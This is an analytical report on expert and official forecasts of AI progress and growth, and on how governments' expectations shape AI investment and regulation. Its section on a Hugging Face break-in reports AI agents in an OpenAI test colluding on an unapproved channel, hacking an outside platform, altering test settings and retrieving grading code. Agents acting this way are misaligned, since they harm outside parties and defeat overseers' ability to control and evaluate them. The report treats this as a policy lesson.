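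Who took part matters more. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%, so they differed little on that question. Including forecasters with timelines as short as those of Lifland and colleagues would have widened that range enormously. An earlier analysis by Cunningham, which Karger and colleagues dispute, concluded that people disagree mainly about AI and much less about economics. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* explains the huge range of published growth estimates in a similar way: AI researchers expect AGI, most economists do not, and the low estimates cover only models of about GPT-4's level. Both accounts can be right, because AI forecasters may disagree with economists about what AI will be able to do, while economists disagree with one another about its effects.

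The survey suggests that a government can't forecast economic growth well by tracking only AI benchmarks. By the economists' estimates, knowing in advance whether the rapid scenario would arrive would remove only about 5% of the variance in growth up to 2030. Knowing that it would arrive would widen the range of likely outcomes, making the standard deviation a third larger. Benchmarks remain useful for spotting dangerous abilities, but a government also needs data on adoption, productivity and jobs to forecast tax receipts or unemployment.

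Experts also struggle to interpret tests of AI's ability to do AI research. METR ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, partly because people disagreed so much about what such tests imply for society (*Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration*, 2025).

### How far AI had come by late 2026

Software has already passed the slow scenario's mark, four years early. By METR's November estimate, recent models succeed half the time on week-long tasks, whereas the slow scenario requires that only for jobs that take a day. The moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all five-day jobs, so current models still fall short of it. (METR's test tasks are also tidier than most freelance work, which has to satisfy a client.)

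AI's progress in research is harder to judge. Solving the Navier–Stokes problem goes far beyond writing a good literature review, but reviewers rejected the CRUX agents' papers, and those agents were far from able to run a lab. Tests of software and mathematics also don't measure progress towards robots that can wash dishes or taxis that can drive anywhere.

On cognitive work, AI in late 2026 is somewhere between the slow and moderate scenarios, with four years left. The 39% probability that economists gave the slow scenario now looks too high, unless slow progress in robotics keeps AI overall in that scenario. Their growth forecasts need much less revision, because they expected the moderate scenario to add only 0.6 percentage points to growth.

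### What newer surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the economic survey, also questions a standing group of experts every month, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In February 2026 it gave LEAP the same three scenarios. The panel's median economist put the chance of rapid progress at 20%, twice the median in the original survey, but the growth forecasts barely differed. Karger and colleagues see the higher probability as early evidence that people now expect AI to advance faster, though LEAP's members are also a different group from the original respondents.

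The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of a question that LEAP repeated in April and May. It asked experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The average among experts who answered both times rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and among superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89. Experts now see a 35% chance that AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did. That is hard to reconcile with LEAP's median forecast in February of only 3% US GDP growth in the late 2040s. Perhaps the experts think that GDP misses most of what matters. They may also be more willing to make bold forecasts on a loosely defined scale than about a familiar statistic.

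The same round asked about AGI, which the institute defined strictly as AI that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050. After accounting for the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100, the experts' probability of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

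A later round, in June and July, covered growth in all advanced economies. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. This is higher than the economists' 3.5%, but LEAP includes many more computer scientists and AI company staff, and its panel had already forecast 5% for the United States in February, so the difference does not mean that experts became more optimistic over the summer.

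The experts also expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid, compared with 85 if it is slow. They expected developing economies to grow hardly any faster with rapid progress than with slow progress, partly because robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries.

### Forecasts that events have tested

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's capabilities. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Each of these famous mathematical problems carries a million-dollar prize. A constant chance of about 6% a year gives 60% over 15 years. OpenAI solved one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, the year after the forecast.

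LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon went out of date even faster. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. At the time, the best model managed 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If this measure has since doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's main one, it passed eight hours in October 2026.

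Forecasts of AGI have moved in the same direction. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that the median date for the first "general AI system" on the forecasting site Metaculus moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. These forecasts are 30 years apart, so at least one of them was badly wrong. Todd's finding that almost everyone had expected slower progress suggests that the older forecast was worse.

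Forecasters have also overestimated progress, so the boldest forecast of capabilities is not always right. Measurable progress in 2025 ran at only 65–75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects have a shorter and different record. Hinton's remark about radiologists was wrong about employment, and Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was much more accurate about technology than about society. Amodei's warning about unemployment could still come true by 2030, but total employment showed no sign of it by mid-2026. The productivity data so far are consistent with both Acemoglu's very low estimate and much higher ones.

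These examples suggest adjusting expert surveys' capability forecasts upwards and being more skeptical of predictions of immediate economic upheaval, but there are too few of them to tell by how much. Nobody can yet score the economic survey's main forecasts, because the earliest are for 2030.

### Who answered, and what influenced them

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and about 3% completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger, less often cited and more often European than those invited. Only 35% worked in North America, although the questions were about the American economy. Only two came from the group of well-known economists that includes Nobel laureates. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for experience and region, which changed the results little. But we can't learn from such corrections whether economists with unusual views about AI were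 more willing to spend a working day on the subject.

The questionnaire may also have biased answers towards the past. Respondents saw a chart of historical growth next to the box for their forecast, and Karger and colleagues suggest that they may have relied on it too much. On the scenario question, respondents could also see how an earlier panel had answered a similar question.

Relying on history is usually wise, given how steady American growth has been, but it fails when something happens that has no precedent in the data. An English economist in 1750 could have extrapolated from centuries of very slow growth and missed the industrial revolution. Superforecasters face the same difficulty, because most earned the title by answering geopolitical questions. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* says AI is tricky to forecast even for them.

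The medians also don't show some extreme views. One superforecaster's range for growth in 2050 went down to −100%, because they saw a 40% chance of human extinction if AGI arrives. Karger and colleagues capped extreme growth rates when they pooled the forecasts, so that a few answers would not dominate. Capping is sensible for describing typical opinion, but a government worried about disasters should also look at the extremes.

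The wording of a question can mislead readers too. The scenario question asked which scenario a future panel of experts would choose most often, rather than asking directly how capable AI would be. An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, which is not a probability. Someone who expects 22% of a panel to pick the rapid scenario may be almost certain that the majority will pick another. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected its report after readers pointed out an error of this kind.

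Most of these surveys also have a common origin. Ezra Karger leads both LEAP and the economic survey (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025), and the two projects use the same scenarios. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

Company leaders expect far more from AI than the experts in these surveys do. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Leaders have an obvious commercial motive to make bold predictions, and Wladawsky-Berger quotes *The Economist*'s suspicion that some of the grandest claims have "at least one eye on marketing". The AI experts in the economic survey, about half of whom worked in the industry, gave rapid progress only a 16% chance.

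Lab leaders have a motive to exaggerate, but their forecasts may still be right. They see unreleased models, and Todd found their short-term predictions unusually good. That record is little evidence that they can predict whether hospitals and law firms will use AI, because labs have no special insight into those decisions.

Experts disagree about AI adoption even over short periods. Gizmodo reports that LEAP's experts expected AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030. The median economist in the survey by Karger and colleagues expected 10%.

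### What official budget forecasts assume

Government projections are mostly lower than the economists' forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% with nine other forecasts of US growth for 2025–2029. Eight of them, including those of the Congressional Budget Office, the Federal Reserve and the IMF, were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The White House's Office of Management and Budget forecast 2.8%, but that need not reflect optimism about AI, because administrations often assume that their own policies will raise growth. For the late 2040s, the two available projections were 1.3% and 1.6%.

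The Congressional Budget Office expects total factor productivity to grow by 0.8% a year in the late 2020s, while the economists expect 1.2%. It also expects labour force participation of about 62% in 2050, almost four percentage points above the economists' forecast. Most of the gap in participation has little to do with AI, since the economists expected participation to fall to 59.2% even with slow AI progress.

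Each of these official figures is a baseline, meaning the single most likely path. Karger and colleagues mention alternative cases only from the consultancy Deloitte, which gives an upside and a downside, and from the OECD, whose alternative concerns the energy transition. Their comparison includes no rapid-AI scenario from a government budget office. Congressional Budget Office staff did, however, attend a seminar on the survey and give feedback.

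A government that plans around a single baseline can miss a problem for its public finances. In the economists' rapid scenario, GDP in 2030 is about 4% larger than in their main forecast, but workers receive 52% of it instead of 54.3%, so total pay is almost the same in both. A budget office that correctly predicted the faster growth and raised its forecast of wage taxes in line with GDP would overestimate those taxes by about 4%.

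## How do officials' expectations of AI affect investment?

Official budget forecasts mostly assume ordinary growth, but governments are already lending and spending because they expect demand for AI to keep rising. They can pay for AI directly, supply land, power and permits, or promise to buy computing time before anyone needs it. Any of these can also encourage private investors. The public money could instead have gone to training, public services or helping firms adopt AI.

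### What four governments said and spent

| Government | What officials said about timing | Decision | Size | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Data-centre developers already want power that will arrive in the mid-2030s | Loans for ten nuclear reactors | $17.5 billion | June 2026 |
| European Union | AI would approach human reasoning in 2026 | Up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI data centres | About €30 billion, up to a third of it public | Announced February 2025, opened to bids July 2026 |
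| China | AI agents and smart devices would pass 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | National AI investment fund | 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) | January 2025 |
| Singapore | AI had turned from an opportunity into a necessity | Computing power, skills and industry support | Over S$1 billion (about $740 million) in five years | February 2024 |

Only the European claim gives a date for anything like human-level AI. In the American claim, Energy Secretary Chris Wright cited "tremendous interest" from developers who would buy the reactors' power (McDermott and Daly, *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*, 2026). Trump's speech about winning super intelligence came three months after the loans, so it cannot have prompted them, although his administration had called AI a race since 2025.

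China's percentages come from guidelines that its cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025. They are adoption targets rather than predictions of what AI will be able to do. The fund predates the guidelines by seven months, and a 2017 national plan had already set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That goal explains the fund better than any new view of when advanced AI will arrive.

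Singapore's government stated its expectations of AI before it committed the money. It published its second national AI strategy in December 2023 and included the funding in the next budget. The total is small, but it comes to more than €100 per resident. Europe's AI gigafactories would cost about €22 per resident in public money if the EU and its member states pay their full share.

### Did Europe's forecast come before its plan?

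In February 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a summit in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She also launched InvestAI there, a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, of which the EU would contribute €50 billion, according to Fortune (2025). The total included €20 billion for gigafactories.

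The wording had changed from "some expect" to "we expect" by May, when von der Leyen argued for a more flexible EU budget. She said that when officials negotiated the current budget, they thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year". EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber of commerce, published the text.

The May forecast cannot have caused the plan, which she had announced in February. The February forecast might have influenced it, but officials must have drawn up a €200 billion plan well before the speech. They also tend to defend the gigafactories on other grounds. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) describes leaders' fears that foreign governments could use Europe's dependence on their technology against it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called access to large-scale computing power "a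 strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates". That argument is more urgent if progress is expected to be fast, but it doesn't depend on human-level AI arriving by any particular year.

Scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw the May statement. Their letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (peberanek, 2025), draws on documents that the Commission released after a long process. The documents showed that she had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia. The scientists called those statements marketing. Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, put the number of signatories at more than 200 and argue that the Commission relies on American executives for its view of AI. Huang has an obvious conflict of interest, since a government that believes his forecasts will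 probably buy more of Nvidia's chips.

A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission was not predicting human-level AI for the following year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested (RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*). That is a much weaker claim than von der Leyen's. But her forecast looks more plausible now than the scientists probably expected. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 2026, though it still lacks judgement in open-ended research. Her conclusion in May was reasonable whether or not the forecast was right, because officials had fixed 90% of a seven-year budget in advance, when they expected AI to matter much later.

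### Land, power and permits

A data centre needs a site, planning permission and a lot of electricity, and governments control or influence all three. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and to offer them federal land. A year later, his administration finalised a $3.26 billion loan for about 100 transmission projects in Texas. *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026) links the loan to data centres' demand for power. The Energy Department's lending office has about $250 billion available for energy projects of all kinds, according to Industrial Info Resources' *DOE Seeking Loan Applicants for U.S. Energy Projects*.

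The $17.5 billion for reactors will pay for components that take years to make, not for construction. Construction could begin by 2030, and the reactors could start running in the mid-2030s if all goes well. The last American plant of the same design opened years late and billions of dollars over budget.

These dates are some evidence of what the government expects. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, the reactors will come much too late to affect who builds it. The reactors make sense if demand for computing power keeps growing into the late 2030s, which is consistent with either a slow or a fast transformation. They are also a fairly safe investment, because factories and homes can use the electricity if AI companies don't want it.

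Control over electricity can let a government shape the AI industry while spending very little of its own money, as a site in southern Ohio shows. SoftBank, a Japanese investment firm, is developing a data centre there that would draw 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of all ten planned reactors. Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch (2026) reported in *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*, in the *Wall Street Journal*, that the US government controls the site's power, that Japan is paying for it under a trade deal, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is helping to decide who gets it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all shown interest.

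### Purchase contracts and guarantees

Europe's main tool for encouraging investment is a promise by the EU and member states to buy computing time from the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, calls these public buyers an "anchor customer" in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). A company with a signed contract with 18 governments can borrow more cheaply than one without committed customers.

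The tender asks for four sites with at least 75,000 AI chips each and three with at least 100,000, or 600,000 chips in total. Yet only about €1 billion of EU money is firm, as Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out. The payment schedule in razomua.media's *European Union to Build Seven AI "Gigafactories"* shows where that figure comes from:

| | First stage | Second stage |
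|---|---|---|
| Four medium sites, each | Up to €100 million | Up to €400 million |
| Three large sites, each | Up to €200 million | Up to €800 million |
| All seven sites | €1 billion | €4 billion |

If member states match both stages, public support will reach the advertised €10 billion. The second stage depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028 and which governments are still arguing about. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November that this dispute was holding up the whole plan. The EU plans to choose the winners in early 2027 and expects the sites to start operating within 18 months.

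Paying in stages is slow, but it limits the damage if the forecasts are wrong. By the time the larger payments are due, officials should know much more about demand. Staged payments are also closer to the flexible planning von der Leyen asked for than a single €10 billion commitment would be.

Companies give guarantees too. Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of financing for the Ohio site, because OpenAI makes no profit and has no investment-grade credit rating. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Nvidia was considering a further $350 billion in chip financing, and that critics call the arrangement circular. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI is most likely to default if demand for AI disappoints, and Nvidia would then have to pay while selling fewer chips.

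### The signal to private investors

The Commission hopes that €10 billion of public support will attract €20 billion from private investors. InvestAI aimed for a higher ratio, with €150 billion from companies and €50 billion from the EU. Neither ratio measures how much investment the public money attracts, because some of the private investment would have happened anyway. If companies would have spent €12 billion of the €20 billion on European AI data centres without help, the public support would attract only the other €8 billion.

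Political signals can also put investors off. When AI shares fell in November 2026, one reason Reuters gave in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) was worry that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, even though no law had changed. The report also mentioned doubts about financing and returns, and nobody can say how much of the fall each concern caused.

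### What the money could have paid for instead

The €10 billion for gigafactories could pay for five million training courses at €2,000 each, enough for about one in 40 European workers. Whether that would be a better use of the money depends on how good the courses are. The two uses compete for funds because competitiveness spending has to fit into the same EU budget as everything else. The World Economic Forum's *Chief Economists' Outlook* (2026) also notes that governments have less room to spend than they did earlier in the decade.

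Private investment in data centres competes for electricians, transformers and power. Chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect data centres to raise utility costs and create few jobs. If a government makes data centres easier to build, households may therefore help pay for them through their electricity bills.

### How much of the investment is public?

Most AI investment is private, at least in the United States and Europe. Carollo and colleagues find that American investment in data centres has surged and will likely rise further as companies build the sites they have announced. The hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, plan to spend $500 billion more on capital investment than they did in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). That increase is about 15 times the size of the whole gigafactory plan.

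The reactor and Texas loans total $20.8 billion. Even if all of it counted as data-centre investment, it would equal only about 4% of the hyperscalers' planned increase. The 4% figure leaves out tax breaks, which many states offer, and counts loans as if they were grants. In Europe, public money could cover a third of the gigafactories' cost, but the firm commitment covers about 7%, assuming member states match the EU's €1 billion. The public share in China is harder to work out because local governments and state-owned firms invest alongside the national fund.

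In November 2026 von der Leyen said that Europe would need at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). The sum for the gigafactories is 6% of that. The money would pay for computing power and Europe's own leading models, and would come from private investors and the next EU budget (trend.at's *Von der Leyen* (2026)). The €500 billion is so far an estimate of what Europe needs, and she has not yet presented her proposal for financing it.

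Governments don't pay for most of the AI investment boom, so officials' expectations can't explain most of it. Those expectations matter more for where companies build and how soon they get electricity.

### The fall in AI shares and the risk of recession

On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). The main index of chip makers' shares did worse, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

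The consultancy Capital Economics forecasts that AI investment will slow in 2027 and fall in 2028, and that the S&P 500 index of large American companies will be 17% below its peak at the end of 2027 (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*).

In the latest regular survey of macroeconomists by the *Financial Times* and the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, dated November 30, respondents named a collapse in AI spending as the most likely cause of the next American recession. Their most common answer for when that recession would start was 2029 or later, so they were identifying the weakest point in the economy rather than predicting a crash. Earlier in the year, *Resilient Growth Meets Rising Uncertainty* (2026), a survey of economists by the financial-industry group SIFMA, found that respondents saw AI investment as both the biggest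 reason growth might beat their forecasts and the biggest reason it might fall short.

A collapse in AI investment would hurt the United States less than the size of the boom suggests. American data centres use a lot of imported equipment, so when companies stop building, imports fall too, which limits the fall in GDP. The larger danger is that people who own shares would feel poorer and spend less. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) uses an estimate that Americans spend 2.7 cents less for each dollar of share wealth they lose. If share values fell by $3 trillion, consumers would spend about $80 billion less, or roughly 0.4% of their total spending. Consumption had been growing by 2.5% a year, so this alone would not cause a recession. Panic in financial markets could make the damage much worse, and nobody knows how to forecast it.

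Large banks also expect American growth to fall from 2.6% in 2026 to 1.9–2.5% in 2027, mainly because growth in AI investment is passing its peak (凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026)). The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, estimates that a crash in AI shares combined with high energy prices would lower world growth by 0.7 percentage points in 2027, but it leaves this scenario out of its main forecast (AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026)). EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026) reports that Taiwan and South Korea, which supply the equipment, would probably suffer more from a pullback than the United States. A smaller economy can thus lose heavily from other countries' expectations even if its own government never bet on AI.

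### Who pays if demand arrives late

Investors who are right about AI can still lose a lot of money if they get the date wrong. Suppose a data centre costs €10 billion, with €6 billion spent on chips that last five years and €4 billion on buildings and power equipment that last 20. If customers arrive two years late, the chips will have lost €2.4 billion of their value and the buildings and equipment €0.4 billion. Together that is more than a quarter of the investment, before counting interest on the debt.

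The owner's shareholders lose first, then the lenders. Private credit firms, which lend outside the banking system, own many AI-related assets. The private equity groups behind them often own life insurers too, and Dayen (2026) argues in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that these insurers end up holding the bad loans. If an insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, up to a limit. Other insurers finance those funds and can often deduct the cost from their taxes, so part of a private loss could reach the public without any politician voting for a bailout.

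A government that has promised to buy computing time must pay for it even if its researchers and firms don't use it. It may also have agreed to a price that looks high two years later, when newer chips do the same work for less. When a government lends money for a power line, it loses money only if the borrower fails to repay, although electricity customers may have to cover the line's cost if the data centres it was meant to supply never open.

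In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse bailout requests. A government would find it harder to refuse if it had spent years telling investors that AI was vital to national security.

### Too little investment or too much

The case for Europe to spend more starts with its dependence on other countries, which supply over 80% of the EU's key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), a Commission website. A Commission report quoted by ABC News notes that the five largest cloud providers in the EU are all American, and warns of risks to the continuity of service. If computing power runs short, American companies could serve American customers first, or the US government could tell them to. Europe could not quickly make up the shortfall, since even the gigafactories need up to 18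 months from selection to opening.

The opposite danger is that assets sit idle, which is expensive in Europe. Electricity there can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, and the chips in a half-used gigafactory would lose value every month.

The gigafactories would end only part of Europe's dependence, because it would still have to import many of the components that data centres need. At the Ohio project's cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, €30 billion would buy around two thirds of a gigawatt, less than a tenth of that site's capacity. This might be enough to keep hospitals and ministries running if a foreign supplier cut them off, but it is hardly enough to catch up with the leading labs.

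### Do countries gain more from adopting AI than from building it?

Most of the economic value of a general-purpose technology comes from using it. In Acemoglu's framework, with the labour saving from Merali's experiment, wide use of AI raises productivity by 3.9 percentage points more than narrow use does. The EU's GDP is about €18 trillion, so the difference is worth around €700 billion a year. If Europe invested the full €500 billion and earned 10% a year, it would gain €50 billion annually. Even a tenth of the €700 billion from wider adoption would be more than that.

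Europe's experience gives the claim some support. Von der Leyen said in August 2026 that European businesses were adopting AI at a similar pace to American ones (The National (2026)). If she is right, firms have not needed a leading lab at home to use AI. But she has political reasons to sound upbeat, and a similar pace may mean that businesses in both places make equally light use of AI. Wan and colleagues found that the main obstacles in the United States were privacy and access to company systems, and building a new data centre would not solve either problem.

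Policies that promote AI adoption also need a goal beyond adoption itself. *Acceleration is not a strategy*, by the British think tank IPPR, argues that governments should deliberately steer AI towards public value. A health service would be doing this if it paid for AI to shorten waiting lists, whereas a government would not if it subsidised any use of AI regardless of purpose.

However, the comparison assumes that foreign companies will keep selling their best models at reasonable prices. If they stop, the gains from adoption shrink or disappear. Suppose adoption is worth €700 billion a year and a cut-off would destroy all of it. Spending €50 billion a year on domestic capacity would then pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a cut-off by about seven percentage points, or kept enough AI running to save an equivalent amount. A country that expects AI to remain an ordinary traded product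 will think the risk of a cut-off is too small to justify the cost. One that expects superintelligence within a few years has more reason to worry, because the owners of such a system might keep it for their own use. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, capital's share of income also rises sharply, so even if a country adopted AI everywhere, much of the gain could go abroad if it owned no part of the industry.

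A country can also protect itself without building frontier models, by owning data centres and running models whose weights anyone can download. No supplier could switch off this AI, though it would not be the very best. The gigafactories could support this approach, since they will offer computing power for running models as well as training them. For a country of Singapore's size, this is probably the only realistic form of independence, because a single site like Ohio's would cost about as much as its economy produces in a year.

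## How do officials' expectations of AI affect regulation?

Officials who expect powerful AI soon have an obvious reason to want more data centres, but it is much less obvious what they should want from regulators. Trump says AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution and has vowed not to "stifle" it (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei also expects enormous changes. He differs from Trump mainly in what he fears, and he wants the US government to be able to block a model's release.

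### One expectation, opposite rules

Trump mainly worries that another country will win. Amodei worries about misuse and about AI systems that act on their own. Some people who share his worry about AI acting on its own would go much further than he does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications.

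People who see AI as an ordinary technology tend to favour rules for particular uses. They have in mind failures like the sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of patients with the condition. A health regulator could have made hospitals check the alarm on their own patients before using it, but a government laboratory testing frontier models for dangerous abilities would never have looked at it.

| What someone expects | What they fear most | Rules they tend to favour | Example |
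|---|---|---|---|
| Game-changing AI soon | Another country gets it first | Few, and mostly voluntary | Trump |
| Game-changing AI soon | Misuse or loss of control | Compulsory tests, licences or a halt | Amodei; Scher and colleagues |
| Gradual change | Harm in particular uses | Rules for each sector, and stronger defences | Narayanan and Kapoor |

A simple inequality shows why the expectation alone settles so little. Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a catastrophe by Δp and raises the chance of losing a race by Δq. If C is the damage from a catastrophe, L the damage from losing and K the ordinary cost of complying, the rule is worth having when

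Δp · C > Δq · L + K

Someone who becomes convinced that superintelligence is near will raise their estimates of both C, the harm from a catastrophe, and L, the harm from losing, perhaps enormously. K, the burden of paperwork, stays the same, so it matters less. But if C and L rise in proportion, their ratio stays the same. If losing would be half as bad as a catastrophe, a rule that makes losing one percentage point more likely has to make a catastrophe at least half a point less likely. Whether it does depends on how well the tests work and how much they slow a lab down, and a forecast of when AI will arrive doesn't help estimate either.

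Company leaders disagree about rules too. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) sets out three proposals from July. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wanted an industry-funded standards body under federal oversight to test models before release. Its reviews would be voluntary but could later become binding. Huang argued that openly available models give cybersecurity defenders more tools. Amodei called for mandatory testing and tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Huang's and Amodei's proposals also suit their businesses, since Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

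### How the White House came to test models

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also called AI a "transformative industry", so he did take the technology seriously. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* links the speech to a belief, then common among Trump's officials, that fears about AI's capabilities were greatly exaggerated. At that point, officials' doubts about the danger led to the same policy as their desire to win the AI race.

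The danger from AI became harder to doubt after Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked the company not to widen access to the model any further, seemingly because officials worried that people would misuse its hacking abilities. The administration made this request even though it wanted America to win the AI race and Mythos was one of the country's best models.

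Officials also drafted an executive order that would have asked labs for access to their most advanced models 90 days before publication. On May 21, 2026, Trump cancelled the signing a few hours before the ceremony. X-Risk Daily's *Trump abruptly cancels AI safety executive order* (2026) attributes this to direct pressure from Elon Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and former AI czar David Sacks. Trump instead said the order "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China (The Washington Times, 2026).

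Less than two weeks later, Trump signed a weaker version of the executive order. It cut the 90 days to about a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Developers can choose whether to take part (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026), and they don't have to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

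If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks that the best models can complete will get about 77% longer during a 90-day review, compared with 21% during a 30-day one. But a lab can keep working on its next model while the government tests the last one, so a review delays sales much more than research. The argument about China therefore seems weaker than Trump suggested, though lost sales leave a lab with less money for chips.

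The order also put security agencies in charge. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* assigns the work on releasing frontier models safely to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, among others. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that the order ties computer security to maintaining American leadership in AI, so it draws on both fears.

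Officials then kept the testing rules secret. A critic quoted by Nolan (2026) in August called the result a "de facto licensing regime", and smaller labs worried that bigger rivals would get a head start. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, said that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* collects reactions from people who saw a win for the administration's safety camp and a defeat for Sacks's side. Because members of the administration disagree, and the rules partly depend on who has influence with the president at the time, it is risky to attribute a single expectation of AI to the administration as a whole.

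### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI says that on July 19 five agents also used other agents' work to run commands on the company's research computers, where they changed test settings and retrieved private grading code.

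*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions other incidents: four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and a testing incident at Meta.

The break-in matters for regulation because it happened during a test. Much of AI regulation applies when a company releases a model or when somebody uses it, but the harm to an outside company required neither. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that risks arise from deployment, which doesn't fit this case well unless running a model inside a lab counts as deployment. Officials can conclude that a test environment should contain its agents without having a view on when superintelligence will arrive.

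### A new name for AI

On September 29, Trump signed an order in which he directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of AI in official correspondence, websites and reports. He had complained that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents SI as a replacement for AI, and Trump also asked Congress to write the new term into law.

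The order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), renames AI "super intelligence". The government's website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, even lists a July 2025 order on data-centre permits among the measures for super intelligence, although the new name changes nothing about the permits. The site's main slogan is that America is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win it.

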